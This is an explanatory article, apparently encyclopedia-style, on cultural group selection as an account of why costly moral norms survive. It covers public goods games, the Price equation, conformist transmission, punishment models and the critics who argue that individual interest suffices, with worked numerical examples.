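# Cultural group selection and the survival of costly moral norms

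## What a costly moral norm is and why its survival needs explaining

Cultural group selection is a proposed explanation of why people keep moral norms that cost them something. One such norm forbids a fighter from betraying his comrades, even to save his own life. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin saw this as a difficulty for natural selection. A man who would rather die than betray the others "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and the bravest, who come to the front in war, die in larger numbers than other men. A coward in the same tribe enjoys the same protection and lives to raise children. If sons take after their fathers, or if young men copy whoever seems to be doing well, each generation should contain fewer men who keep the norm, until nobody does, yet people have continued to die for their comrades.

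Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and other researchers of cultural evolution explain this by enforcement within groups combined with competition between groups that have different norms. They use "cultural group selection" to mean the spread of socially learned traits because groups with those traits grow, survive, attract members or are imitated more than other groups. Their critics think individual interest, properly counted, is enough to explain it. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

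A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group share, and people who violate it meet with disapproval or punishment. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, Smith (2020) stresses that what people think they should do can differ from what they do. Mukogodo parents, for example, say that sons are preferable, a view they probably took over from higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters. A norm that nobody acts on is not costly, so its survival needs little explanation.

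A norm is costly if people who follow it do worse than violators in the same group, leaving aside any punishments or rewards. In an army that shoots deserters, for example, standing one's ground may be safer than fleeing, but the norm against desertion is still costly because the punishment also needs explaining. A moral constraint, such as the ban on betrayal, is a norm that forbids an act even when the act would bring an advantage.

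### Costly in which sense?

Giving away half a carcass can be costly to a hunter in three ways. In the short run, he has half as much meat tonight, whatever he gets back later. He bears a cost relative to his group if he ends up worse off than the neighbours who keep their own meat and eat his. This can happen even if giving leaves him better off than keeping the whole carcass would have, for instance because well-fed companions help him defend the camp. He bears a lifetime cost if giving still leaves him worse off than keeping the meat would have, after counting everything he ever gets back in return gifts, a good name or a share of the group's victories.

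Biologists call behaviour altruistic when an organism helps others at a cost to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* adds that they measure both the help and the cost in expected offspring and ignore intentions. This definition doesn't specify which kind of cost counts, and Smith found three in use. Some writers on human cooperation, among them the economists Ernst Fehr and Herbert Gintis, have called behaviour altruistic when it carries a short-run cost. Theorists of multi-level selection, who study selection within and between groups together, look at the cost relative to the group. Theorists of kin selection, who start from the individual and its relatives, count only the lifetime cost.

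Authors who use either of the broader definitions report that altruism between unrelated people is everywhere, while those who count effects over a lifetime call the same sharing and fighting mutually beneficial. Both can agree completely about which behaviour will become more common. Smith also notes a shift among defenders of cultural group selection. Some of their earlier work presented the theory as an explanation of altruism, but by 2017 Boyd was writing that it predicts group-beneficial norms upheld by self-interest, "not that people will be altruists". Samuel Bowles and Gintis, however, continued to describe the punishment of norm-breakers as a sacrifice.

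The disagreement is only partly verbal, though. The two camps also disagree about whether the hunter gets his meat back, which nobody can find out just by watching him give. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point out that an act that lowers a person's fitness for the moment may be costly or profitable in the end, depending on which explanation of it is right. Defining costly norms by comparison with violators in the same group leaves that question open, which is an advantage because the two camps disagree about it.

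### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with a simple game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe this public goods game as a dilemma because a contribution returns less than its cost to the contributor but more than its cost to the group as a whole. Each player therefore earns the most by giving nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone gives everything. With two players who can only choose whether or not to give, the game is the prisoners' dilemma. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* lists group hunting and military defence among the real-world goods that people can enjoy without contributing.

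Cooperating can be costly in one sense but not in another. Suppose it costs 1, and every member of the group, cooperator or not, gains 5 times the share of members who cooperate. In a group of 100, one more cooperator raises that share by a hundredth and everyone's gain by 0.05. The group gains 5 in total at a cost of 1, but the new cooperator gets back only 0.05 and ends up 0.95 worse off than if he had defected. In a group of four, one more cooperator raises the share by a quarter and everyone's gain by 1.25, so he ends up 0.25 better off than if he had defected. He is still 1 worse off than any defector in the group, who gets the same 1.25 without bearing the cost.

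Theorists call the cooperation in the group of four "weak" altruism and the cooperation in the group of 100 "strong" altruism. Weak altruism can spread even if people fall into groups at random, because cooperators themselves gain from it. Smith explains that strong altruism can spread only if cooperators are grouped together more often than they would be by chance. Kin-selection theorists would count only strong altruism as altruism. The same norm of sharing or fighting can therefore benefit its followers in a small band and harm them in a large army, which is one reason large-scale cooperation is hard to explain.

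In laboratory public goods games, people give more than pure egoists would. When anonymous players repeat the game, they give less over time, though giving rarely stops altogether. *The stability of conditional cooperation* treats these as the two standard findings of a large literature. Researchers disagree about why giving declines. Cooperators may give less because they are disappointed by how little others give, or confused players may be learning how to earn more. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated what 616 Swiss participants learned about their groupmates' decisions from what they learned about their own earnings, and concluded that self-interested learning mattered more. On either explanation, a cooperative norm is hard to sustain in a bare public goods game.

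### Copying the successful

People learn much of their behaviour from others, by imitation and teaching, and they can learn more from some people than from others. Payoff-biased imitation means copying those who do best. It works very well for choosing a fishing hook, but it eliminates a costly norm within a single group, because the people who violate the norm do best. Smith cites economic games in which players who could see one another's results copied the high earners, and cooperation often fell because the high earners were the most selfish.

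Culture also changes what "doing well" means. A custom succeeds when people take it up, whether or not they are related to those who already follow it, while a gene succeeds through its carrier's descendants. Smith gives the example of competing firms. When a badly run firm closes and others copy its rival, the rival's way of working spreads, even though the failed firm's employees find jobs elsewhere and have as many children as before. Darwin had already seen that cultural and reproductive success can differ. He wrote that a man who gives his life from a sense of glory may rouse the same wish in others by his example, and so do more for his tribe than by leaving sons who take after him. This makes the puzzle slightly easier but does not solve it, since the group still has to sustain its admiration for the hero while the living free riders prosper.

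### Change within groups and change between them

Darwin's main explanation was competition between tribes. He argued that high morality gives a man little or no advantage over others in his own tribe, but that a tribe with many highly moral men would defeat most other tribes. Both claims can be true because the first compares men within a tribe and the second compares tribes.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In group A 80% cooperate, and in group B 20% do. Everyone starts with a success of 10, cooperating reduces it by 1, and each person gains 5 times the share of cooperators in their group. Success here means the number of successors a person leaves, whether children or imitators, and successors behave exactly like the person they follow.

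| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Success of a cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Success of a defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Average success | 13.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Cooperators after one round | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Defectors beat cooperators by 1 in each group, so cooperators' share of each group falls. Their share of the whole population still rises, because most of them live in the group that grows faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same pattern in a model of competing strains, where a strain can shrink as a fraction of every group and still expand overall.

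The Price equation, which the chemist turned evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970, separates the two movements. For a population divided into groups, Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, writes it as

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, p) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of cooperators in a group, $\bar{p}$ is their share in the whole population, and $\Delta$ is the change from one round to the next. $w$ is the average success of a group divided by the average success of the population, so a group with $w = 1$ keeps the same share of the population. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over groups, giving larger groups more weight. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)$, is positive when groups with more cooperators tend to be more successful.

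After one round, each group makes up $w$ times its old fraction of the population, and its share of cooperators has moved from $p$ to $p + \Delta p$. The share of cooperators in the whole population is therefore $\mathrm{E}(w(p + \Delta p))$. Subtracting the old share, $\mathrm{E}(p)$, leaves $\mathrm{E}(wp) - \mathrm{E}(p) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta p)$. Since $w$ averages 1, the first two terms are by definition the covariance of $w$ and $p$.

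In the example, $w$ is 13.2/12 = 1.1 for group A and 0.9 for group B. Group A is 0.1 above the average in success and 0.3 above it in cooperation, and group B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Between-group selection therefore raises the cooperators' share by 3 percentage points. Within-group selection lowers it by 1.3 points, the average of the losses inside the groups (1.2 points in A and 1.5 in B) weighted by $w$. The difference is the 1.7 points in the table.

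Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, insists that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that someone who does not know the game needs exactly that explanation. Under the equation, a costly norm spreads only if the gain between groups exceeds the loss within them, but the equation does not show whether real groups meet this condition.

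We can do the same calculation from the individual's side. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, states that a helping trait spreads when $rb > c$, where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to those who receive the help, and $r$ their relatedness. Between full siblings $r$ is a half, and between cousins it is an eighth. Common descent is the usual source of $r$, but the rule requires only that helpers meet other helpers more often than non-helpers do, whatever the reason, and Smith's definition covers traits acquired from culture as well as from genes. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is $r$ (and also F_ST, the share of the variation in cooperation that lies between groups). With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, $rb$ is 1.8, which is greater than $c$,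 so cooperation spreads.

Gardner concludes from this agreement that the long dispute between kin selection and group selection had little substance. Smith is more cautious, because some theorists accept the equivalence only under narrow conditions. The equivalence comes into question when the value of one person's help depends on whether others help too. In the example, the benefits add together, so the two methods must agree.

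### Why the gain does not last

The example favors the cooperators more than it appears to. If the groups had started at 70% and 30% cooperators, $r$ would have been 0.16, $rb$ only 0.8, and the cooperators' overall share would have fallen from 50% to 49.6% in the first round. The groups have to be very different for the between-group gain to outweigh the within-group loss, and the process itself does nothing to maintain that difference.

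Suppose that after the first round everybody mixes and forms two new groups, each with 51.7% cooperators. The covariance is now zero because the groups have the same share of cooperators, so only the loss within groups remains. After one more round, the share of cooperators falls to 49.6%, below where it began. Migration and intermarriage mix groups in the same way, but more slowly.

Keeping the two groups strictly separate only delays the cooperators' decline. If the groups keep growing by the same rule and never exchange members, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight rounds, to about 59%, and then falls. By then group A makes up more than four fifths of the population, so its faster growth can add little more to the overall share, while defectors continue to gain within it. The cooperators' share is back at 50% after seventeen rounds and keeps falling towards zero.

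Group A must also have room to grow. If land or food limits each group to 100 people, Group A's greater success adds no members, and the overall share falls to 48.7% in the first round. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss a general form of this problem, called the cancellation effect. When people compete with the same neighbours they help, the competition can cancel the benefit of helping. They find that a version of this effect also operates between groups, making it harder, but not impossible, for costly cooperation to evolve.

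*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports an experiment on an extreme cooperator, one that destroys itself, and shows how much groups may have to differ for such a type to survive. When the subgroups all started with a similar proportion of these cooperators, the Price equation gave a negative total and the type could not persist. It persisted when the experimenters divided the population so finely that most subgroups were uniform. The threshold was a mean subgroup size of about 1.5. Human groups are never that small, so something other than small size would have to keep them different.

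For much of the twentieth century, many biologists, including the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, assumed that natural selection works for the good of the group or the species. In the 1960s John Maynard Smith and George Williams argued that selection between groups is usually too weak for that. Richard Dawkins later called the problem "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists outbreeds them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a mutant will very probably arise and spread before competition between groups can act, because individuals reproduce much faster than groups do. Hamilton's theory of kin selection offered another explanation of altruism in animals, and group selection fell into disrepute. In the 1970s Price's equation made it a legitimate way to account for evolutionary change again, but that did not make it a strong force, especially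 on human genes, which migrants carry from group to group. In 1985 Boyd and Richerson made the case for cultural group selection. A migrant cannot change her genes, but she can adopt her new neighbours' customs. If newcomers do this reliably, either because they copy the majority (conformist transmission) or because the neighbours punish those who do not, groups can exchange members in every generation and still keep different norms.

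## The case that groups with better enforced norms win out

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain the survival of costly norms in two steps. Within a group, people copy and punish one another in ways that maintain a norm, more or less regardless of what it is. Groups with different norms then compete, and the norms of the more successful groups spread.

The argument depends mainly on its first step. In the earlier example of two groups, the growth of the better group could outrun the defectors' gains only for a while. If something stops defectors from gaining, groups can stay different even while people move between them, and a small advantage over its neighbours is enough for the better group to win out. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, argue that kinship and reciprocity cannot stop defectors from gaining in a large society. In the models they rely on, reciprocity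 rarely sustains cooperation in groups of more than about ten people unless the members are close relatives, and in groups of 100 or 1,000 it is virtually hopeless.

### Copying the majority

Conformist transmission is a tendency to copy the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose 60% of the hunters in a village share their meat. A boy who copies one hunter at random has a 60% chance of becoming a sharer. If he looks at three hunters and does what most of them do, his chance is 64.8%. When every boy learns this way, the proportion of sharers rises to 64.8% in the next generation and reaches 97% after five. In a neighbouring village that starts at 40%, the same way of learning reduces sharing to 3% over the same period. Two fairly similar villages can therefore become almost opposites without anyone considering whether sharing is a good idea. A few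 newcomers make little difference, because their children mostly copy the local majority.

People probably evolved this tendency because it helped them learn, rather than for the sake of cooperation. Working out for oneself what to eat or whom to marry is slow and risky, and what most people do is often a good guess. In earlier modelling, Henrich and Boyd found that heavy reliance on conformist transmission outcompetes both learning alone and copying one's parents under a wide range of conditions, especially when the problem is hard. By conformist transmission they mean taking the popularity of a choice as evidence of its worth, as distinct from going along with a crowd to avoid looking odd. Many of the older conformity experiments did not separate the two.

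Conforming to the majority can mislead people when they decide whether to cooperate. Henrich and Boyd accept that this side effect is genetically maladaptive. They think it persists because cooperative dilemmas are so varied, from harvest rituals and irrigation to taxes and meat sharing, that people could hardly recognise them all and stop conforming in those cases.

Their model sets this tendency against payoff-biased imitation. The change in the share $p$ of people who follow a given practice is

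$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,[(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\Delta b + \alpha(2p-1)]$$

Here $\Delta b$ is how much better off people are under the practice than under its alternative, and $\beta$ rescales that difference to run from −1 to 1. The weight on conformism, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the formula describes exactly the boys who follow the majority of three.

Suppose nearly everyone cooperates and nobody punishes. Cooperators do worse than defectors, so $\beta\,\Delta b$ is −1, while $2p-1$ is close to 1. The bracket is then $-(1-\alpha) + \alpha$, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is greater than a half. Henrich and Boyd rule out such strong conformism because it would stop any new practice from spreading, however useful. The rescaling makes the threshold the same whether a norm demands a small sacrifice or a large one. This seems too strict, and elsewhere in the paper they allow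 that conformism might sustain a norm that demands little sacrifice. Norms that demand a large sacrifice need some other mechanism to sustain them.

### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

In 1992 Boyd and Richerson published *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Their claim that punishment allows behaviors other than cooperation to evolve is as important as their claim about cooperation.

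In a hypothetical group of 50 people, complying with the norm costs 1. When someone violates it, each of the other 49 pays 0.05 to take 0.1 away from him, so the violator saves 1 and loses 4.9. As in the earlier example, everybody gains 5 times the share of members who comply. The table shows what one person earns in a round, depending on what the other 49 do.

| What the person does | The others all comply and punish | The others neither comply nor punish |
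|---|---|---|
| Complies and punishes | 4.00 | −3.35 |
| Complies but never punishes | 4.00 | −0.90 |
| Violates | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first group a violator does far worse than everyone else, so people who copy the successful will comply. In the second group the violators do best. Someone who tried to introduce the norm there alone would lose something by complying and another 2.45 by punishing 49 people, each of whom would lose only 0.1. About ten punishers are needed to make violation unprofitable. A group with more than that tends to keep the norm, and one with fewer tends not to acquire it. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no one does better by changing his behaviour alone, and which one a group ends up in depends on accidents of history.

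Now suppose the norm requires each member to burn food worth 1, which benefits nobody. In a group that enforces this, compliers earn −1 and a violator earns −4.9, so the norm is as stable as before, although everyone would be better off without it. Members comply because violating would leave them worse off, whether or not the norm benefits the group. Punishment of this kind could uphold food sharing, a dress code or a ruinous funeral custom, provided members lose less by complying than the 4.9 they would lose by violating.

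Punishment is also wasteful. Punishing one violation takes 4.9 from the violator and 2.45 from the punishers combined, a total of 7.35, while the missing contribution would have added only 4 to the group's net earnings. The group gains only if the threat deters violations well enough that members seldom have to punish.

### Who punishes the people who do not punish?

The table shows a round in which nobody else breaks the rule, so it leaves out a difficulty. If one other member does break it, those who comply and punish earn 3.85, while those who comply but leave the punishing to others earn 3.90. These second-order free riders save only 0.05 per violation, but if people copy whoever does best, they will slowly increase until fewer than ten punishers remain. Breaking the rule will then once again earn more than following it.

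Henrich and Boyd reject the usual ways of avoiding the problem. Many social scientists leave punishment to the state, but people cooperated before there were states, and the state plays almost no part in many small societies today. Others assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, though any attempt to harm someone involves at least some small loss. In 1992, Boyd and Richerson proposed a "moralistic" strategy that also punishes people who fail to punish. If everyone follows it, a second-order free rider saves 0.05 and loses 4.9. But then somebody must punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd ask whether people really do this, and say the infinite version "seems like a mathematical trick".

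They propose instead that a weak conformist tendency can sustain punishment, even though it is too weak to sustain cooperation without punishment. Suppose members of the group of 50 make mistakes 1% of the time, so that a violation happens every other round on average. Punishing then lowers each member's payoff by about 0.025 a round. The largest possible difference in payoffs is about 5, which is what someone would lose if all the others punished him for not punishing. Rescaled by that maximum, the gain from not punishing is about 0.005, so a conformist weight just over 0.005 offsets it. Without punishment, sustaining cooperation required a weight above 0.5.

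Adding further stages of punishment lowers the requirement again. If $e$ is the rate of mistakes, $\phi$ the cost of punishing, $\rho$ the loss it inflicts, and $N$ the size of the group, the conformism needed to stabilise punishment at stage $i$ is approximately

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{e\phi}{\rho}\,(Ne)^{i-1}$$

At stage 2, people punish those who did not punish violators at stage 1. They have occasion to do so only when one person violates the norm by mistake and another then forgets to punish him. If a group averages half a mistake per round ($Ne = 1/2$), each added stage halves the conformism threshold, to 0.0025 and then 0.00125. As long as the average is below one mistake per round, any conformism, however weak, will stabilize punishment at some stage. Stable punishment at that stage makes punishing advantageous at the stage below, and so on down to cooperation itself.

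This result depends on how the model represents imitation. In the model, people's tendency to copy those who are more successful is proportional to the difference in payoffs, so a loss of 0.025 has very little effect compared with a possible loss of 5. If people were more sensitive to small differences, they would have to be more conformist to keep punishing. The model also needs people to be conformist about cooperation and punishment in particular, and Smith's review found little sign of that in laboratory games.

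Conformism and punishment can also sustain cooperation together. By Henrich and Boyd's formula, the conformist weight must be about 0.09 if punishment offsets nine tenths of what a violator saves, and about 0.33 if it offsets half. They suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than the risk of a penalty warrants, and why people wait in line and vote. A group that gets the same cooperation with less punishment also has more resources left over, which matters when groups compete.

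#### Rare violations and competing groups

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses competition between groups to help explain how altruistic cooperation between non-relatives can last. Earlier models had suggested that it could last only in small groups. The new model relies on an asymmetry between cooperating and punishing. In a group of 50 where nobody punishes, a defector comes out ahead of cooperators by 0.9 in every round, no matter how many others cooperate. In a group of punishers who defect by mistake 1% of the time, a second-order free rider, who cooperates but doesn't punish, comes out ahead by 0.025. Competition between groups may easily make up for a loss of 0.025 even when it is much too weak to make up for a loss of 0.9.

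This model assumes that groups replace one another often enough to remove those whose punishers have dwindled. It also assumes that violations are already rare. When punishers are few, they face violators everywhere, and the asymmetry puts them at a disadvantage. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* treats competition between groups as one of two distinct paths to altruistic punishment. On the other path, people can stay out of the joint project, so the population never gets permanently stuck in a state where everyone takes part and cheats.

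#### Acting together

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) object that punishers in the earlier models act alone and automatically. Ethnographers describe people who first gossip and find out who else is angry, then act together, but only if they expect it to work and most of the group thinks it legitimate.

In the 2010 model, groups of 18 form and stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, people who are willing to punish give up a small part of their payoff to signal it. If a punisher sees at least a certain number of other signals, he cooperates and joins in punishing defectors. If he sees fewer, he defects like the rest and punishes no one, so he loses only what he gave up to signal. Punishers also lose less, even in total, when more of them act together. If cooperating takes 1 unit from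 a person's payoff, punishing alone would take 1.5 units in the main version of the model. Four people punishing together lose about 0.09 units each, or 0.375 in total.

Suppose punishers act only if their group has at least four of them. In a group with exactly four, each one benefits from being a punisher, because without him nobody would punish and cooperation would collapse. With fewer than four, his signal is wasted, and with more, he takes on the burden of punishing when the others would have done it without him. Punishers therefore increase as long as groups with exactly four are common enough for the gains there to outweigh the losses elsewhere, and then settle at a stable share of the population. Second-order free riders cannot overturn this, because they displace the defectors who never punished and leave the number of punishers about the same.

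It is harder to explain how punishers get started. If groups form at random, the first few punishers are usually alone in their groups and die out. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then let group members resemble one another slightly more than they would by chance, with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough figure for human foraging groups. Punishers who wait for one, two or three others can now spread from very small numbers if a contribution gives the group four times what it costs the contributor, but not if it gives only twice the cost. Groups of 18 with four punishers still achieve about two thirds of the gains they could get under higher thresholds.

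The result holds only if signaling requires a large enough sacrifice to deter bluffers. It also depends heavily on how much punishers reduce their total losses by acting together. If four punishers together lost as much as one acting alone, punishment would have to be much more common before it became stable. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used a public goods game in which punishment depended on numbers in a similar way. Their groups of ten undergraduates learned to coordinate punishment over successive generations of players.

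This answer relies less on competition between groups than the other proposed answers do. When groups form at random, a punisher in the stable mixture does exactly as well as he would if he stopped punishing, so he sacrifices nothing. Someone who believes that individual interest explains human cooperation could accept most of the model.

#### Withholding help

In *Indirect Reciprocity Can Stabilize Cooperation without the Second-Order Free Rider Problem* (2004), Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd modeled punishment that requires no sacrifice from the punisher. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Over many later rounds, they take turns being in need, and the others can help. People help those in good standing and refuse those who did not contribute.

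To compare this with the group of 50, suppose that helping lowers the giver's payoff by 0.05 and raises the recipient's by 0.1. A member whom the other 49 each refuse to help once loses 4.9, as a violator did under punishment. But each of the 49 saves 0.05 by refusing, whereas punishing him lowered their payoffs by 0.05 each. Second-order free riders therefore gain nothing by being lenient. People also can't use this as an excuse to refuse everybody, since anyone who refuses a member in good standing loses their own good standing.

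The model needs a group whose members already help one another and know what everyone has done. The effort of tracking reputations rises steeply with group size, as *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out, and this limits how much reputation can explain about large-scale cooperation. Withholding help, like punishment, can also support a useless norm, because the members have to agree on what puts someone in bad standing and they could agree on failing to burn food.

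### Competition between settled groups

Enforcement therefore explains why norms last, but not why so many of them benefit the group. Henrich and Boyd state that universal defection is also an equilibrium of their model, and that the model alone does not explain why most groups would avoid it. They attribute this to competition between groups that have settled on different stable sets of norms, a process theorists call equilibrium selection.

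With a 1% mistake rate and a single stage of punishment, Henrich and Boyd's formula gives members of a group of 50 that enforces cooperation about 3.8 each, after subtracting the cost of all punishment. Members of a same-sized group that enforces the burning of food get about −1.1, and members of one that enforces nothing get 0. None of these groups will change much from within, because conformists do best in each of them. In terms of the Price equation, the loss within groups has almost disappeared, so any gain from competition between groups counts nearly in full.

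Competition can take three forms. In the first, which Darwin described, one group replaces another. A cooperative group produces more, supports more children and can field a larger army. It grows and splits, while weaker groups scatter or lose their land. This is the slowest form, since a norm can spread only as fast as groups break up and others replace them. Smith accepts as beyond dispute that larger and better organised societies have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. That shows groups competing, but the farmers also had more food and better tools, so it is hard to say how much their norms contributed to their success.

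People can also copy a more successful group while their own group survives. Payoff-biased imitation undermines cooperation within a group but favours it between groups, because the people doing best are then members of the cooperative group. However, a single imitator who goes home and cooperates among defectors loses 0.9, and if he also punishes them he loses 3.35. About ten people have to start punishing at about the same time. This is more likely if the contrast in wealth is obvious, or if the first to change is a leader whom others follow. According to Henrich and Boyd, later modelling by Boyd and Richerson showed that a norm good for the group can spread in this way from a single group to many others, fairly quickly and under a wide range of conditions.

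Third, people may leave for a group where life is better. Migration need not make groups alike if newcomers adopt the local norms. The successful group then grows and keeps its norms. The group they left shrinks and becomes easier to defeat, or its leaders copy foreign customs to keep people from leaving.

Imitation and migration are fast because a person can change customs or homes several times in a life, but they require contact between groups and borders that people can cross. Imitation also requires that outsiders can see what makes a group successful. The rules of a complicated institution may exist only as habits spread among many people, none of whom could describe the whole, so a visitor may copy the ceremony but miss what makes the institution work. In such cases, the slow form of cultural group selection may be the only way for the institution to spread.

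All three forms depend on differences between groups, but they also reduce those differences. They can continue only if something keeps producing new ones, whether chance, local experiment or the tendency of conformist groups to diverge.

### How norms may have shaped genes

In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) also think that this process changed human nature. They find Darwin's idea of competing tribes "perfectly plausible, as far as it goes", but as an account of genes it runs into the problem of migration. Under their alternative, the "tribal social instincts" hypothesis, groups with better norms won out through cultural competition. People lived for a very long time under norms that others enforced, and genes that helped them do so became more common.

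The second part of this does not need competition between groups. In the group of 50, someone who breaks the norm by mistake saves 1 and loses 4.9, so a gene that makes such mistakes rarer benefits its carrier. Similar effects can follow if people avoid marrying rule-breakers or take less care of children who break the rules. Henrich and Boyd show that in a group with enough punishment, such a gene spreads by ordinary selection on individuals. The gene can also survive in a group without enforcement. It makes little difference there because defectors in the model never cooperate by accident.

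The same paper describes a case in which the process is reversed. If strong conformism maintains a norm and punishment is light, people who break the norm by mistake may gain more than they lose, and genes for making such mistakes can spread. This requires a conformist weight above a third, which Henrich and Boyd think unlikely. It would happen in the groups that competition favours most, which are favoured because they devote the fewest resources to punishment. Henrich and Boyd also doubt that one general disposition to cooperate would suit every society. Where people cooperate in fishing but not in war, a man with such a disposition might fight when nobody else does.

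Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated the evolution of minds that care about norms. Each agent inherited a tendency to value what the group's rules prescribed and a tendency to value doing what most others did. Agents lived in groups of 16 and played 40 rounds of a social dilemma in which they could cooperate, punish or do neither. Groups with more cooperation were more likely to survive and multiply, while within each group, individuals who earned more had more offspring. Half the members of every group moved elsewhere in each generation.

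The populations began almost entirely selfish and evolved for 30,000 generations. Under rules that put a high value on punishing, respect for the rules evolved to a moderate level and more than 80% of agents cooperated. Fewer agents cooperated under rules that put a very high value on cooperation. In one case, where cooperation was valued twice as much as punishment, only about 3% cooperated. Perhaps such rules mostly produced agents who cooperated but didn't punish, so others could exploit them.

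Conformism did not evolve in these runs. Kido and Takezawa then gave the first generation a fair amount of it, assuming, as Henrich and Boyd do, that people had already become conformist for other reasons. Cooperative societies could now take two forms, one relying on punishment and the other on conformity. The simulation supports the claim that respect for norms can evolve under competition between groups even with heavy migration. It cannot show how good norms beat bad ones, because Kido and Takezawa chose the rules and kept them the same in every generation.

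Evidence from real people is less direct. Richerson and colleagues point out that chimpanzees raised by humans learn many human behaviours but never become full members of a human community, so some of the difference must be innate. They find their strongest support in the "work-arounds" that modern institutions such as armies and states use to get people to cooperate on a far larger scale than a tribe. They take these as signs that human instincts evolved for tribal life. But people whose instincts had evolved through kinship and reciprocity in small bands would need work-arounds too, so this evidence does not strongly favour the cultural account over its rivals.

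### Does anyone still lose by following the norm?

Smith sorts the accounts that defenders of cultural group selection give into three versions, and the meaning of "costly" differs between them.

In the older version, which Smith calls maladaptive, people who follow a costly norm are worse off for it, even after counting everything they get back. His example, from Richerson and Boyd's 2005 book, is a religious group whose members help one another, next to a group where nobody helps anybody. Some members of the religious group stop believing and benefit from help they no longer return. The believers would do better to join them, but most people copy the majority, so the group stays religious and outcompetes its neighbour. If conformism weakened, the norm would soon disappear.

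The later version, which Smith calls normative, rests on punishment, rewards and reputation. Boyd set it out in 2017, and the group of 50 is a simple example, since anyone there who breaks the norm ends up worse off. Following the norm is costly only before punishment is counted, but that cost still matters because the higher it is, the more enforcement the group needs. The published version of Richerson, Boyd and Henrich's chapter (2003) likewise requires only a short-run cost. Any net cost now falls on those who punish rather than those who comply, though in some of the models punishers lose almost nothing or nothing.

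Many accounts combine normative and maladaptive explanations. In Henrich and Boyd's model, norms make cooperation beneficial to the individual, while punishing others is slightly disadvantageous and persists because of conformism.

Smith's third version does not specify what happens inside the group. Peter Turchin, Paul Smaldino and others argue that burdensome institutions can spread because they help societies compete, above all in war, even if nothing makes them stable within a society. People who follow the norms may do worse than others in their group and still gain from belonging to a group that wins.

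The versions disagree about what would happen if groups stopped competing. In the third version, costly institutions would decay, because only competition maintains them. In the other two, they could last a long time, because competition explains how a norm spread, and something inside the group explains why people still follow it. On the later version, a soldier stands his ground because running away would be worse for him, and this would remain true after competition between groups ended, as long as his comrades still punished deserters.

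## The case that individual interest is enough

Critics of cultural group selection think that most people who follow costly norms are acting in their own interest, like a soldier who fears punishment from his comrades. They argue that if enforcement makes a norm worth following, self-interest explains why people follow it, and competition between groups may have had little to do with its survival. They also doubt the parts of the theory in which people still lose out, by copying a norm that harms them or by punishing offenders at a small loss to themselves.

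### Copying costly behaviour

A child who copies only useful customs should leave more descendants than one who copies whatever most people do and so picks up some harmful customs. Natural selection should therefore make people selective about what they copy. West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011), in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, object on these grounds to theories that take the tendency to copy for granted. André and Morin (2011), in *Questioning the cultural evolution of altruism*, apply the point to altruism in the strict sense, meaning help that leaves the helper worse off over a lifetime. They argue that culture can produce such altruism only where people learn from others in ways that are bad for the learner.

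In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014), El Mouden, André and colleagues use the Price equation to separate the success of a custom from the success of a gene. Even if a custom of dying for the group won followers, any gene that made people resist it would also spread, because those who resisted would have more children. Over time, fewer people would be open to the custom.

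The strength of this pressure depends on how well people can tell costly customs from useful ones. Suppose a girl grows up among 20 useful customs, each worth 1 to her, and one costly norm that reduces her gain by 1. If she copies everything, she gains 19, and if she copies only what is good for her, she gains 20. But choosy learners make mistakes. If she also rejects a tenth of the useful customs, she gains only 18, less than if she had copied everything. Being choosy is better only if she wrongly rejects fewer than one useful custom in 20. But if the norm reduces her gain by 5, being choosy is better as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than one in four.

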